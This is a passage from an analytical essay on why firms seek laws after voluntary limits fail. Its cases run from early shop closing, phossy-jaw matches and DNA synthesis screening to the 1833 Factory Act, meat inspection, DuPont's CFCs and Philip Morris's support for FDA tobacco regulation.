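Such comparisons have a selection problem, because firms choose whether to join. Suppose each member's plant releases 100 tonnes of pollution a year and each non-member's plant releases 60, perhaps because the dirtiest firms most need a better reputation. If the code then makes every member cut 10 tonnes, each member's plant still releases 30 tonnes more than a non-member's, so a simple comparison would suggest that the code had failed.

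Comparing the changes instead of the totals would give the right answer here, since members cut 10 tonnes and non-members none. But if the dirtier plants would have cut 15 tonnes anyway, because they still had cheap improvements to make, a useless code would seem to have worked. The bias can also run the other way, if firms join because they expect trouble with their plants and want protection from criticism. Much as Polinski and colleagues adjusted for the habits of CVS's customers, researchers can match plants by size, products and past pollution, but they cannot match them by their managers' reasons for joining.

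The results for Responsible Care count against a large benefit from the code, though they do not prove that it made any firm pollute more. If the firms that joined had been those that cared more about pollution, members should have looked better than non-members even if the code did nothing, and they did not.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American electricity companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards at all of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every plant. Their situation was close to the one in the last column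 of the table of disaster losses, where a firm loses more than it gains from its own carelessness.

Unlike Responsible Care, the institute sent teams to each plant to watch the operators at work and grade what they saw. The teams included experienced staff from other companies, and a company could not satisfy them with a written policy alone.

The chief executives also learned each other's grades at private meetings. An executive whose plant had done badly had to face peers whose businesses he was putting at risk and who understood the technology well enough to reject a poor excuse. The institute kept the grades from the public, which made it easier for staff to be frank with inspectors but left outsiders unable to judge whether the inspectors were strict.

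Poor grades could cost money as well. The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer, which took the institute's assessments into account.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency with the power to close a plant, backed up the institute. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, inspections by fellow operators had found poor management, but the owner did not act on it until the commission closed the plant. By Rees's account, the institute had pressed the owner for years to improve, with little success. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives left.

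The institute's effect on nuclear safety is hard to measure. Every American operator joined, so the results aren't skewed by which firms chose to join, but there are no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators would have learned something from the accident even without the institute.

Most of the companies also had an advantage that is rare in competitive industries, because they were regional monopolies in those years and state regulators considered their costs when setting their prices. A company that spent more on training its operators had little reason to fear losing customers to a careless neighbour, whereas the master potters did have that fear.

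## Laws that firms sought after voluntary limits had failed

Among Victorian shopkeepers, American match manufacturers and suppliers of synthetic DNA, some firms wanted to limit a harmful practice but others would not follow, and the campaign moved to the legislature. These trades lacked two advantages that had helped American nuclear operators, which had a regulator that could shut a plant and, in most cases, no competitors for their customers.

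### Early closing

British factory law did not cover shops. Webb and Cox (1891), in *The Eight Hours Day*, put the usual working day of shop-girls, barmaids and waitresses at twelve or thirteen hours. The early-closing movement, which dated from the 1840s, asked shopkeepers to agree on a common closing time.

An agreement to close early need not cost shopkeepers much. If every grocer in a street closes at eight, most customers come earlier and buy the same groceries. But if one grocer stays open, he gets all the late customers, and some of them may start coming to him during the day too. Campaigners complained that a single shop staying open could undo an agreement, because its neighbours went back to closing late to win back their customers.

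The grocer who stayed open may have been serving people who could hardly shop earlier, which is a better reason than taking his neighbours' trade. Webb and Cox reported, for example, that omnibus drivers worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day. A grocer with many such customers might lose sales by closing early even if every other shop on the street did the same.

Shop assistants had little power to force the matter themselves. Webb and Cox noted that few workers belonged to a trade union, and that even a well-funded union could fail. Scottish railwaymen, who sometimes worked 19 or 20 hours at a stretch, had recently struck for a ten-hour day and given in after five weeks. (Webb and Cox were arguing for an Act of Parliament, so the example suited them.)

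Sir John Lubbock, a banker and member of Parliament, took up the shop workers' cause. His Act of 1886 limited shop workers under eighteen to 74 hours a week, but his bills to set closing hours for shops failed. The Shop Hours Act of 1904, a compromise, let a local council order all shops of one class to close at a fixed hour, but only if the occupiers of at least two thirds of those shops approved.

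That vote is direct evidence on whether most firms want a law to bind them. Two grocers might both be open at ten at night, though one would gladly close if his neighbours did and the other would rather everybody stayed open. Their conduct does not show which of them is in a collective action problem. The vote can distinguish them, because the first gains from a closing order and the second loses. It is also better evidence than a petition, since a shopkeeper who votes for an order may soon have to obey it. And because each shop counted once, a few leading firms could not decide for a whole trade. The 26 potters of 1863, about one in seven, would have been far too few to carry such a vote.

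The early results gave the claim little support. In June 1905, according to Hansard, the Home Secretary listed the two closing orders that councils had made so far. They came from Barnsley and Swansea, and both applied only to barbers and hairdressers. The House of Lords received one more in August, from Ballymoney in the north of Ireland. Barbers may have found it easier to agree because no other kind of shop could take their customers. A grocer who closed by order might lose sales of tea and candles to a general store that stayed open.

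Three orders do not show that most shopkeepers opposed early closing. The Act was new, and somebody had to organise each application. The threshold was also high. In a town with 90 grocers, an order needed the support of 60. If 50 wanted it, 25 did not and 15 never replied, it would fail even though supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one. And where nearly all the grocers agreed, they might have closed early without applying for an order.

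Parliament later relied less on consent. The Shops Act 1911 made shops close for one half-day a week, with exemptions for certain trades, and a council could extend the half-day to an exempt trade if two thirds of its shops approved. Much of the Commons debate was now about details. According to Hansard, the bill let a council choose the closing day only if most shopkeepers agreed on one, and an MP named Glyn-Jones wanted to require the council to choose. Another proposed clause would have capped opening at 70 hours a week and let the shopkeepers of each trade and district decide how to spread them. Both proposals would have given shopkeepers a say in how the limit worked but not in whether there was one. The two-thirds test for closing orders, however, was still law in the Shops Act 1950.

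### White phosphorus matches

Workers who breathed the fumes of white phosphorus in match factories often developed phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone decayed. Matches made with phosphorus sesquisulphide did not cause the disease but cost more. Many European countries had already banned white phosphorus matches by 1909, when the American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group, began campaigning against them in the United States.

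Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, writes that nearly all the interested parties supported a legal ban on white phosphorus. No state wanted to act first, however, because a ban in one state would raise costs in its own factories while factories elsewhere carried on as before. The states were therefore in much the same position as competing firms, and even a state government that wanted the ban might wait for a national one. This is a different failure from a broken agreement among manufacturers.

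In 1912 Congress imposed a tax of two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches, enough to make them unprofitable. It used a tax because judges at the time allowed it little power to regulate factory conditions directly. The tax applied in every state at once, so no state had to act before the others.

The Diamond Match Company, the leading American manufacturer, held the American patent rights to the safer match, which is grounds for suspicion. MatchPro's *Match Manufacturers* (2001), a collectors' bulletin, credits Diamond with the first non-poisonous match in 1910 and says that it voluntarily put the invention in the public domain in 1911. "First" can only mean first in America, given the earlier European bans on poisonous matches.

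An example with invented costs shows why the patent mattered. Suppose a case of white phosphorus matches costs $10 to make and a case of the safer ones costs $11. A firm that switches alone spends $1 more per case than its rivals. If a law forces everyone to switch while Diamond holds the patent, Diamond can charge its rivals a royalty of $2 a case, raising their cost to $13 while its own stays at $11. Or it can refuse to license the patent and take the whole market. Without the patent, the same law would leave every maker with a cost of $11.

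A ban would therefore have been very valuable to Diamond in 1910 and much less so after it gave up the patent. Without the patent, the ban in the example raises every maker's cost by the same $1, so it does not meet Salop and colleagues' condition for a dominant firm to gain. But Diamond gave up the patent in the middle of the campaign, when other manufacturers and legislators had good reason to refuse a law that would give it a monopoly. Diamond may have had to give up the patent to get the law at all, so its decision is weak evidence of generosity.

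Diamond could still have gained in smaller ways. It had a head start with the new process, and the cost of converting a factory would have hurt small makers most. Cheaper poisonous matches could also no longer undercut its safer ones, but that is the legitimate benefit of a binding rule, and every other careful maker shared it. MatchPro describes Diamond as dominating the American industry under William Fairburn, its president from 1915. That proves little about the tax, because Diamond was a merger of twelve companies and had been very large for decades. A better test would compare Diamond's market share and the number of small manufacturers just before and just after the tax. For now, the surrender of the patent rules out the largest gain a critic could allege.

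### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. Someone could use the same service to help build a dangerous virus, so a careful supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping.

Some DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). They did so partly for security and partly because of the law. In 2004 Congress made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared they might unwittingly break the law by filling an order. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter using an invented company name had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium to harmonise their practices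 and lobby for well-defined regulation, which they wanted in place before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology.

In 2007 five German firms founded a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology. Its draft code required a human expert to assess the closest match to each order. Expert time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. If the check cost a hypothetical $5 an order, it would add 1 per cent to a $500 order but 10 per cent to a $50 one. A supplier that skips the check can therefore undercut a careful rival by a larger percentage as the price of DNA falls.

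In July 2009, two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, broke with the other firms by proposing an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, with no human review. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who was studying the industry, called the dispute "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a news article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

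Competing firms restored a higher standard within months, without a law. Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms already did, and its proponents withdrew it by September. In November, GeneArt attended the meeting that settled the German group's code, but DNA2.0 did not, according to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. Later that month both companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to screen sequences and customers under a common protocol. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* explains that the protocol lets members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. Markus Fischer of Entelechon, one of the German firms, still expected legislation to complement his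 group's code once the field matured, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*.

The IGSC's weakness is that some firms never joined. Its five founders said in a 2009 press release, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. By 2026 it had 36 members, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* puts their share of the market at about 80 per cent. One figure measures capacity and the other market share, but they suggest that a substantial minority of the industry has remained outside for seventeen years. Membership doesn't guarantee continued good screening either. A supplier must show that it can screen when it joins, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says that the consortium does not require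 a retest. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had a similar gap in its early years.

Covering four fifths of the market still leaves much of the danger in this trade, though that share would be impressive for most voluntary codes. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that one lax supplier can be enough for a buyer with bad intentions. A firm that screens therefore pays the full cost of screening, while its less careful rivals cancel part of the benefit.

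### Who wants compulsory screening

Leading suppliers now ask for a law. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, quotes Emily Leproust, chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, who says most companies are good actors but "there are some companies that are not good actors". ARI also says the IGSC has long called for rules to put competitors on equal terms.

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would require DNA suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits, with fines of up to $750,000 for companies. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton reports that Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo Bioworks and Aclid endorsed it. In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google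 DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page from FAI, which co-organised the letter.

The suppliers' requests fit every motive a firm may have for wanting a law. A general duty would bind the suppliers that never joined the consortium and protect the trade's reputation from a scandal at a careless firm. A law the suppliers had helped to write might also spare them another like the 2004 law. The duty might burden smaller competitors too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that many leading American firms already meet the standards in the Senate bill, so compliance would cost them little extra. The IGSC gives votes only to companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis, so its requests represent the larger firms best.

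Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn of this danger and suggest encouraging independent screening companies, so that small suppliers can buy the service instead of building their own. Aclid sells such a service, so the bill it endorsed would bring it customers. The AI companies in the open letter were asking for a rule on another industry, since the burden, as ChinaTalk notes, falls mainly on DNA suppliers.

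The suppliers screened for years before any law required it, and the bill they endorsed contains audits and fines. Both facts count in their favour, but neither is conclusive evidence of their motives.

Government had its own reasons for delay. In 2006 an official advisory board recommended common compulsory standards and proposed that federally funded researchers should have to use compliant suppliers. Epstein and colleagues report that officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it more easily and would not have to create a regulator. Officials issued that guidance in 2010. The government did not introduce the funding condition until 2024, and in May 2025 a new administration told agencies to revise or replace it. Mehta and Hopkins blame the delay in Congress on gridlock and disputes between committees, and do not report organised resistance from suppliers.

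### The rules in late 2026

The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

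Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. NTI also cites an acknowledgement in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. But suppliers must now qualify to sell to federally funded customers, which gives them an incentive to be careful. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, but only some of those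 buyers have federal money, so the incentive is smaller than that figure suggests.

Only Congress can extend the duty to the rest of the American market. The Senate bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending in November 2026, and NTI wants Congress to combine them.

In their October 2026 article, Mehta and Hopkins describe two different approaches elsewhere. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance in 2024, with no penalties for suppliers that ignore it. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the Act to be adopted in 2027, so suppliers that want a general duty to screen were still waiting for one on both sides of the Atlantic.

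### Trades that never petitioned

Refusal to join did more damage in these cases than cheating by members. The grocer who never agreed to close, the state that kept its phosphorus factories and the DNA supplier outside the IGSC had not broken any promise. The potters had expected the same problem. A law can bind firms that refuse to join, but legislators were slow to use it that way. The Act of 1904 left the decision to the shopkeepers, and the American DNA policy does not cover private buyers. Of the measures that took effect, only the match tax bound a whole industry from the start.

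All three cases entered the history of regulation because somebody asked for a law. Agreements that hold rarely lead to petitions, so the sample is biased towards failure. Suppose 100 trades had each made a voluntary agreement, of which 70 held and 30 failed. If 20 of the trades with failed agreements petitioned for a law, and only one of the others did, a historian who searched for petitions would find 21 trades, 20 of them with failed agreements. The historian would put the failure rate at 95 per cent, when it was 30 per cent.

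Voluntary limits that held are easier to overlook than those that failed and led firms to seek a law. If GeneArt and DNA2.0 had kept to their cheaper standard, the 2009 quarrel might now be a common argument for regulation, but they gave the standard up within about two months, and few people outside the trade remember the dispute. The early closing of shops offers a chance to correct this bias, because after 1904 any class of shop in any town could apply for a closing order. A historian could choose towns at random and use local newspapers to find out when each trade closed, whether or not it ever applied. The trades that closed early without an order would be those whose voluntary agreements held.

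## Laws that fell harder on the rivals of the firms that backed them

Diamond gave up the patent that would have let it profit most from the match tax. Critics say that large firms in four other industries backed laws because the laws would cost their competitors more than themselves: the owners of Britain's steam-powered textile mills, Chicago's meatpackers, the chemical company DuPont and the cigarette maker Philip Morris.

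### Steam mills and water mills

The potters of 1863 asked Parliament to extend a law that already covered textile mills. Earlier acts on children's work in the mills had no means of enforcement. According to *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012), the Act of 1833 banned the employment of children under nine and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and everyone else under eighteen to twelve. It also required two hours' schooling for the children and created inspectors who answered to the Home Office.

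In *Factory Regulation* (1977), the economist Howard Marvel argued that the leading manufacturers intended the Factory Act of 1833 to cut their competitors' output and so raise the price of textiles. As Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) explains, the big mills mostly ran on steam, while many smaller ones ran on river water and had to stop during droughts and floods. The owners of these smaller mills then wanted children to work long hours to catch up. The Reform Act of 1832 had given manufacturers more seats in Parliament, and a year later Parliament passed the Factory Act, which steam mills could comply with more easily.

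In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, Nardinelli (1980) estimates that children's share of the workforce in 1835 was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills than in steam mills. At the low end of that range, children made up 14 per cent of workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills. Suppose the Act cost a mill a shilling a week for each child it employed. For every 100 workers, a steam mill would pay an extra 14 shillings a week and a water mill 21. If the price of yarn rose enough to cover the water mills' extra cost, the steam mill would gain 7 shillings a week per 100 workers.

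That gain depends on water mills having higher costs than steam mills, so that their costs set the price. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that manufacturers long considered water power cheaper but preferred steam because it was reliable. But the Act could also raise prices by stopping water mills from making up lost time.

The UK Parliament's *Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833* let a mill that had stopped for too little or too much water work three extra hours a week to make up the lost time, but only within six months of losing it. A mill could therefore recover at most about 78 hours from any one stoppage, or six and a half twelve-hour days. This clause is evidence against a plan to ruin the water mills, although it would not have helped them much after a long drought.

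Marvel also found that the authorities penalised smaller mills disproportionately. According to Jane Takes On History, he was not certain whether this was because the large owners had used their influence or because the small mills had broken the law more often. *The Industrial Revolution* supports the second explanation. It calls the small mills and water mills "the worst in every respect" and blames irregular working for the cruellest treatment of children. It adds that these mills were already dying out, so their later decline is poor evidence that the Act destroyed them.

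Other accounts credit or blame different groups for the factory laws. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in 1837 that the adult spinners had started the campaign. He thought they wanted a ten-hour day for themselves, knew that Parliament would not legislate for adults, and hoped the mills could not run without the children. Karl Polanyi, writing in 1944, thought landowners had backed factory laws to resist the mill owners, whose demand for cheap food threatened rents. *The Ten Hours Movement and the Working-Class Family in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain* (Creighton, 2021) describes the campaign for a ten-hour day as a large working-class struggle. Andrew Ure, whom Özgür describes as giving industrialists unlimited support, attacked the factory laws fiercely in 1835.

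These accounts are compatible with Marvel's, because the people who start a campaign may not control the resulting law. The spinners had wanted a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen. The Act let those aged thirteen and over work twelve hours, and by Senior's account it left the spinners paying more for older assistants. Manufacturers may have helped shape the Act. But the figures on child workers show only that steam-mill owners could have gained from it, and Jane Takes On History, which is sympathetic to Marvel, doubts that he proved his case.

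Fewer children worked in the mills afterwards. William Cooke Taylor, an opponent of the factory laws, reported that the number aged nine to thirteen in Manchester's factories fell from 21,977 in May 1835 to 10,627 in February 1839. The timing suggests that the Act had some effect, since Nardinelli notes that inspectors began enforcing it only after the factory census of 1835. But Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of jobs in English cotton mills had already fallen significantly before effective legislation. Özgür reports Nardinelli's view that rising incomes and new machinery were already speeding the decline and that the Act added to it. Some children may have been no better off. Taylor complained that those who lost their jobs went into mines and other unhealthy work or became vagrants, and that their families lost the children's wages.

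### Who should pay the meat inspectors

American meatpackers first took an interest in government inspection because they were losing foreign customers. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024). The big Chicago packers came to see a federal inspector's approval as a guarantee that would reopen those markets.

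Both the packers and their competitors had reasons to want the Meat Inspection Act of 1891. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, argues that this Act and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 both partly reflected fear of the Chicago packers among local slaughterhouses, which were losing trade to cheap refrigerated beef, and among farmers who sold the packers their livestock. Local butchers had already lobbied twenty state legislatures to require the inspection of live animals, which would have kept out beef slaughtered in Chicago.

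It made inspection compulsory for exports and optional for meat sold between states, with taxpayers paying for both. The packers were pleased at first, but then found that they bore the loss when an inspector condemned an animal, while small firms without an inspector did not. Some packers secretly sold the condemned meat.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had lobbied for the stronger Meat Inspection Act of 1906 to create a cartel that the government would enforce. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, agrees that the Act enriched the packers but rejects Kolko's account of how it began. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about diseased meat and filthy working conditions in the Chicago plants, and sales of meat fell. Two officials sent by President Theodore Roosevelt reported rotten wooden tables and workers spitting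 on floors where they also put meat. The Department of Agriculture's own investigators accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation, but they were hardly neutral, since the novel had accused government inspectors of overlooking diseased animals.

Senator Albert Beveridge drafted a bill to make inspection compulsory for all meat sold abroad or between states. It also let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules and charged the packers for the inspectors. The Senate passed it in May. The packers' allies in the House of Representatives then drafted a version that returned the cost to taxpayers. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers at the House hearings, said they had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they lost no animals to condemnation and paid nothing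 for inspection. In late June the Senate accepted taxpayer funding.

The packers' resistance to the fee fits poorly with Kolko's argument. If they had mainly wanted to burden their rivals, they might have accepted a fee that small plants would have found harder to pay. Their resistance suggests that they cared at least as much about their own costs and about keeping a free mark of quality. Wilson's complaint about small firms is ambiguous. He was asking for a rule that would hurt his competitors, but the rule already applied to his own company and not to theirs.

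Smaller packers suffered more from the Act. The number of firms selling meat between states fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Newman explains that the department could refuse to send an inspector to a plant it thought too small, which shut the plant out of interstate trade. The sanitary rules also required separate machinery for some products, and the large plants needed fewer changes. Over the same four years, profits at Armour, one of the biggest packers, rose from 6 per cent of its net worth to over 9 per cent.

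These figures overstate the big packers' victory. Some of the 623 missing firms may have kept selling within their own states, where the Act did not apply. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 per cent in 1908 to 69 per cent in 1919, after a wartime boom in exports, but had fallen to 58 per cent by 1929. By then, refrigerated lorries had helped move slaughtering closer to the farms.

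The benefit to people who ate the meat is harder to measure. Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, a concession that carries some weight because he thinks the Act harmed the public on balance. He also cites an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound, about a quarter of the price. He argues that Americans usually cooked their meat thoroughly, which killed most of what the inspectors were looking for, and that better refrigeration and shorter journeys would have reduced the danger anyway. He may be right about parasites, but cooking did not help customers who did not want to buy diseased meat at all. It is reasonable to believe that the harm fell, but we can't reliably say by how much without counts of illness before and after 1906.

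### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

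DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer that made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Johnson Wax acted on its own and its competitors copied it, as in a race to the top, because worried consumers were already turning away from aerosols.

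The American government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, but European governments did not follow, and European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. The ban had bound DuPont but not its foreign rivals. Smith (1998) reports that between 1980 and 1986 the company led the industry's opposition to further controls and insisted that any new ones should be international.

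In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that the growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont publicly backed limiting emissions worldwide, and it later supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty in which industrial countries agreed to halve their production of CFCs by about the end of the century.

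Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's economic interests did much to shape that treaty. CFCs had become a commodity with low profit margins and made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Even at five times the price and half the volume, revenue would be two and a half times as high. Making the substitutes would also require difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most competitors out. But customers had no reason to pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments removing CFCs from sale. Small producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose because they could not make the substitutes.

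The prospect of profit does not explain why DuPont waited until 1986 to support limits on CFCs. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when CFCs were already making only a small profit. Some substitutes were too toxic and the others were too expensive to compete, but a ban on CFCs would have removed their cheaper rival. Yet when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them, and it then stopped spending money on substitutes. By 1986, the scientific evidence had changed and regulation had become more likely.

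DuPont also does not seem to have had a replacement ready to sell, although European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough. Smith found that after DuPont began to support limits, its research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average. It reached the average only in 1988, once the treaty had made a market for them likely.

The threat of American rules also mattered. One of the two DuPont scientists and the director of the industry alliance both thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. Another law for the United States alone might have repeated the losses of 1978, so DuPont reasonably wanted a treaty that would also bind its European rivals. It also had reason to prefer a slower international timetable to a stricter American law, because it wanted 20 to 30 years for the change and the EPA wanted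 ten.

Events in March 1988 gave more weight to the science. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". (Greenpeace quotes the letter in *Du Pont*, a hostile study of the company.) Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

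He may have been telling the truth, because DuPont had already done most of the financial thinking. Maxwell and Briscoe believe that the company had chosen its direction in 1986 and that the new findings only made it move faster. DuPont's head of external affairs also warned colleagues that another producer would take the credit if the company hesitated. The evidence best fits the explanation that science and the threat of regulation made DuPont act, and that the expected profit made the decision easy to approve.

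DuPont did not behave consistently afterwards. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation, quotes DuPont's testimony of January 1990 that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995 and said the government had asked it to. The profits were also less secure than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals.

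The harm still fell. *The Refrigerator Revolution* reports that governments strengthened the treaty until it required industrial countries to end production by 1996 and gave developing countries ten more years. DuPont reported in the mid-1990s that it had cut its production for sale by 75 per cent since 1986. Emissions fall more slowly than production because old refrigerators and foam continue to leak. But INSEAD (2026), summarizing a business-school case on DuPont, says the company's decision to stop contributed to a healing of the ozone layer that scientists documented some 30 years later. The substitutes also did some harm, since HFC-134a, which carmakers adopted for air conditioning, warms the climate more than the same amount of carbon dioxide.

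### Philip Morris and the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

On 22 June 2009 President Barack Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over how companies make and market cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, had supported it for years. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it.

*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's internal documents, reports that the company changed tactics in the late 1990s after unprecedented defeats in court and a collapse in public opinion. These setbacks seem to explain why it had stopped fighting regulation. In 1998 Philip Morris and the three other major tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. A year later, while the industry was still contesting the FDA's authority in court, an internal presentation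 quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* described it as "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions such as how to measure a reduction in harm. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, also trace the company's funding of programmes to help young people stop smoking to its concern about regulation.

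According to these documents, Philip Morris was trying to recover its standing and influence the rules. They do not show a plan to handicap Reynolds or Lorillard, though a company facing so many lawsuits had good reason not to put one in writing.

The company had plenty of time to influence the bill. Similar legislation passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation* says that lobbyists for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, gave members of Congress summaries of the 2007 version before its sponsors introduced it. This early access shows that Altria was close to the people who wrote the bill, though it doesn't prove that the company wrote any of the text.

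Critics called the tobacco bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris's rivals argued that the bill's limits on new products would lock in the company's market share, Associated Press's *Congress passes historic tobacco bill* reported. That share was 50.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2008, according to Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, a critical opinion column. Americans bought more packs of Marlboro that year than of all the Reynolds and Lorillard brands combined. A brand that almost every smoker knows needs advertising less than one trying to win those smokers over. Macedoni and Weinberger, two economists who study lobbying, add that testing and reporting requirements were less of a burden for Philip Morris because of its size.

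The fee that the Act charged the industry to fund the FDA's work did not have this effect. The Congressional Budget Office expected the fee to rise from $235 million in 2010 to $712 million in 2019. If companies pay in proportion to their sales, Philip Morris pays about half of the total and the same amount per packet as its rivals.

Public health groups supported the bill for their own reasons. In *U.S. Senate Passes Historic Legislation to End Big Tobacco's Unfettered Access* (2009), the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network welcomed the Senate's 79–17 vote and said that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. In Yandle's terms, the cancer campaigners were the Baptists and Philip Morris was the bootlegger.

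Some critics thought the campaigners had made a bad bargain. Senator Bob Bennett voted against the bill because he thought it did too little to reduce youth smoking and contained loopholes that helped the big companies. The blog Tobacco Analysis (2009) argued that Philip Morris would never have supported a bill that substantially threatened its sales and long-term profits.

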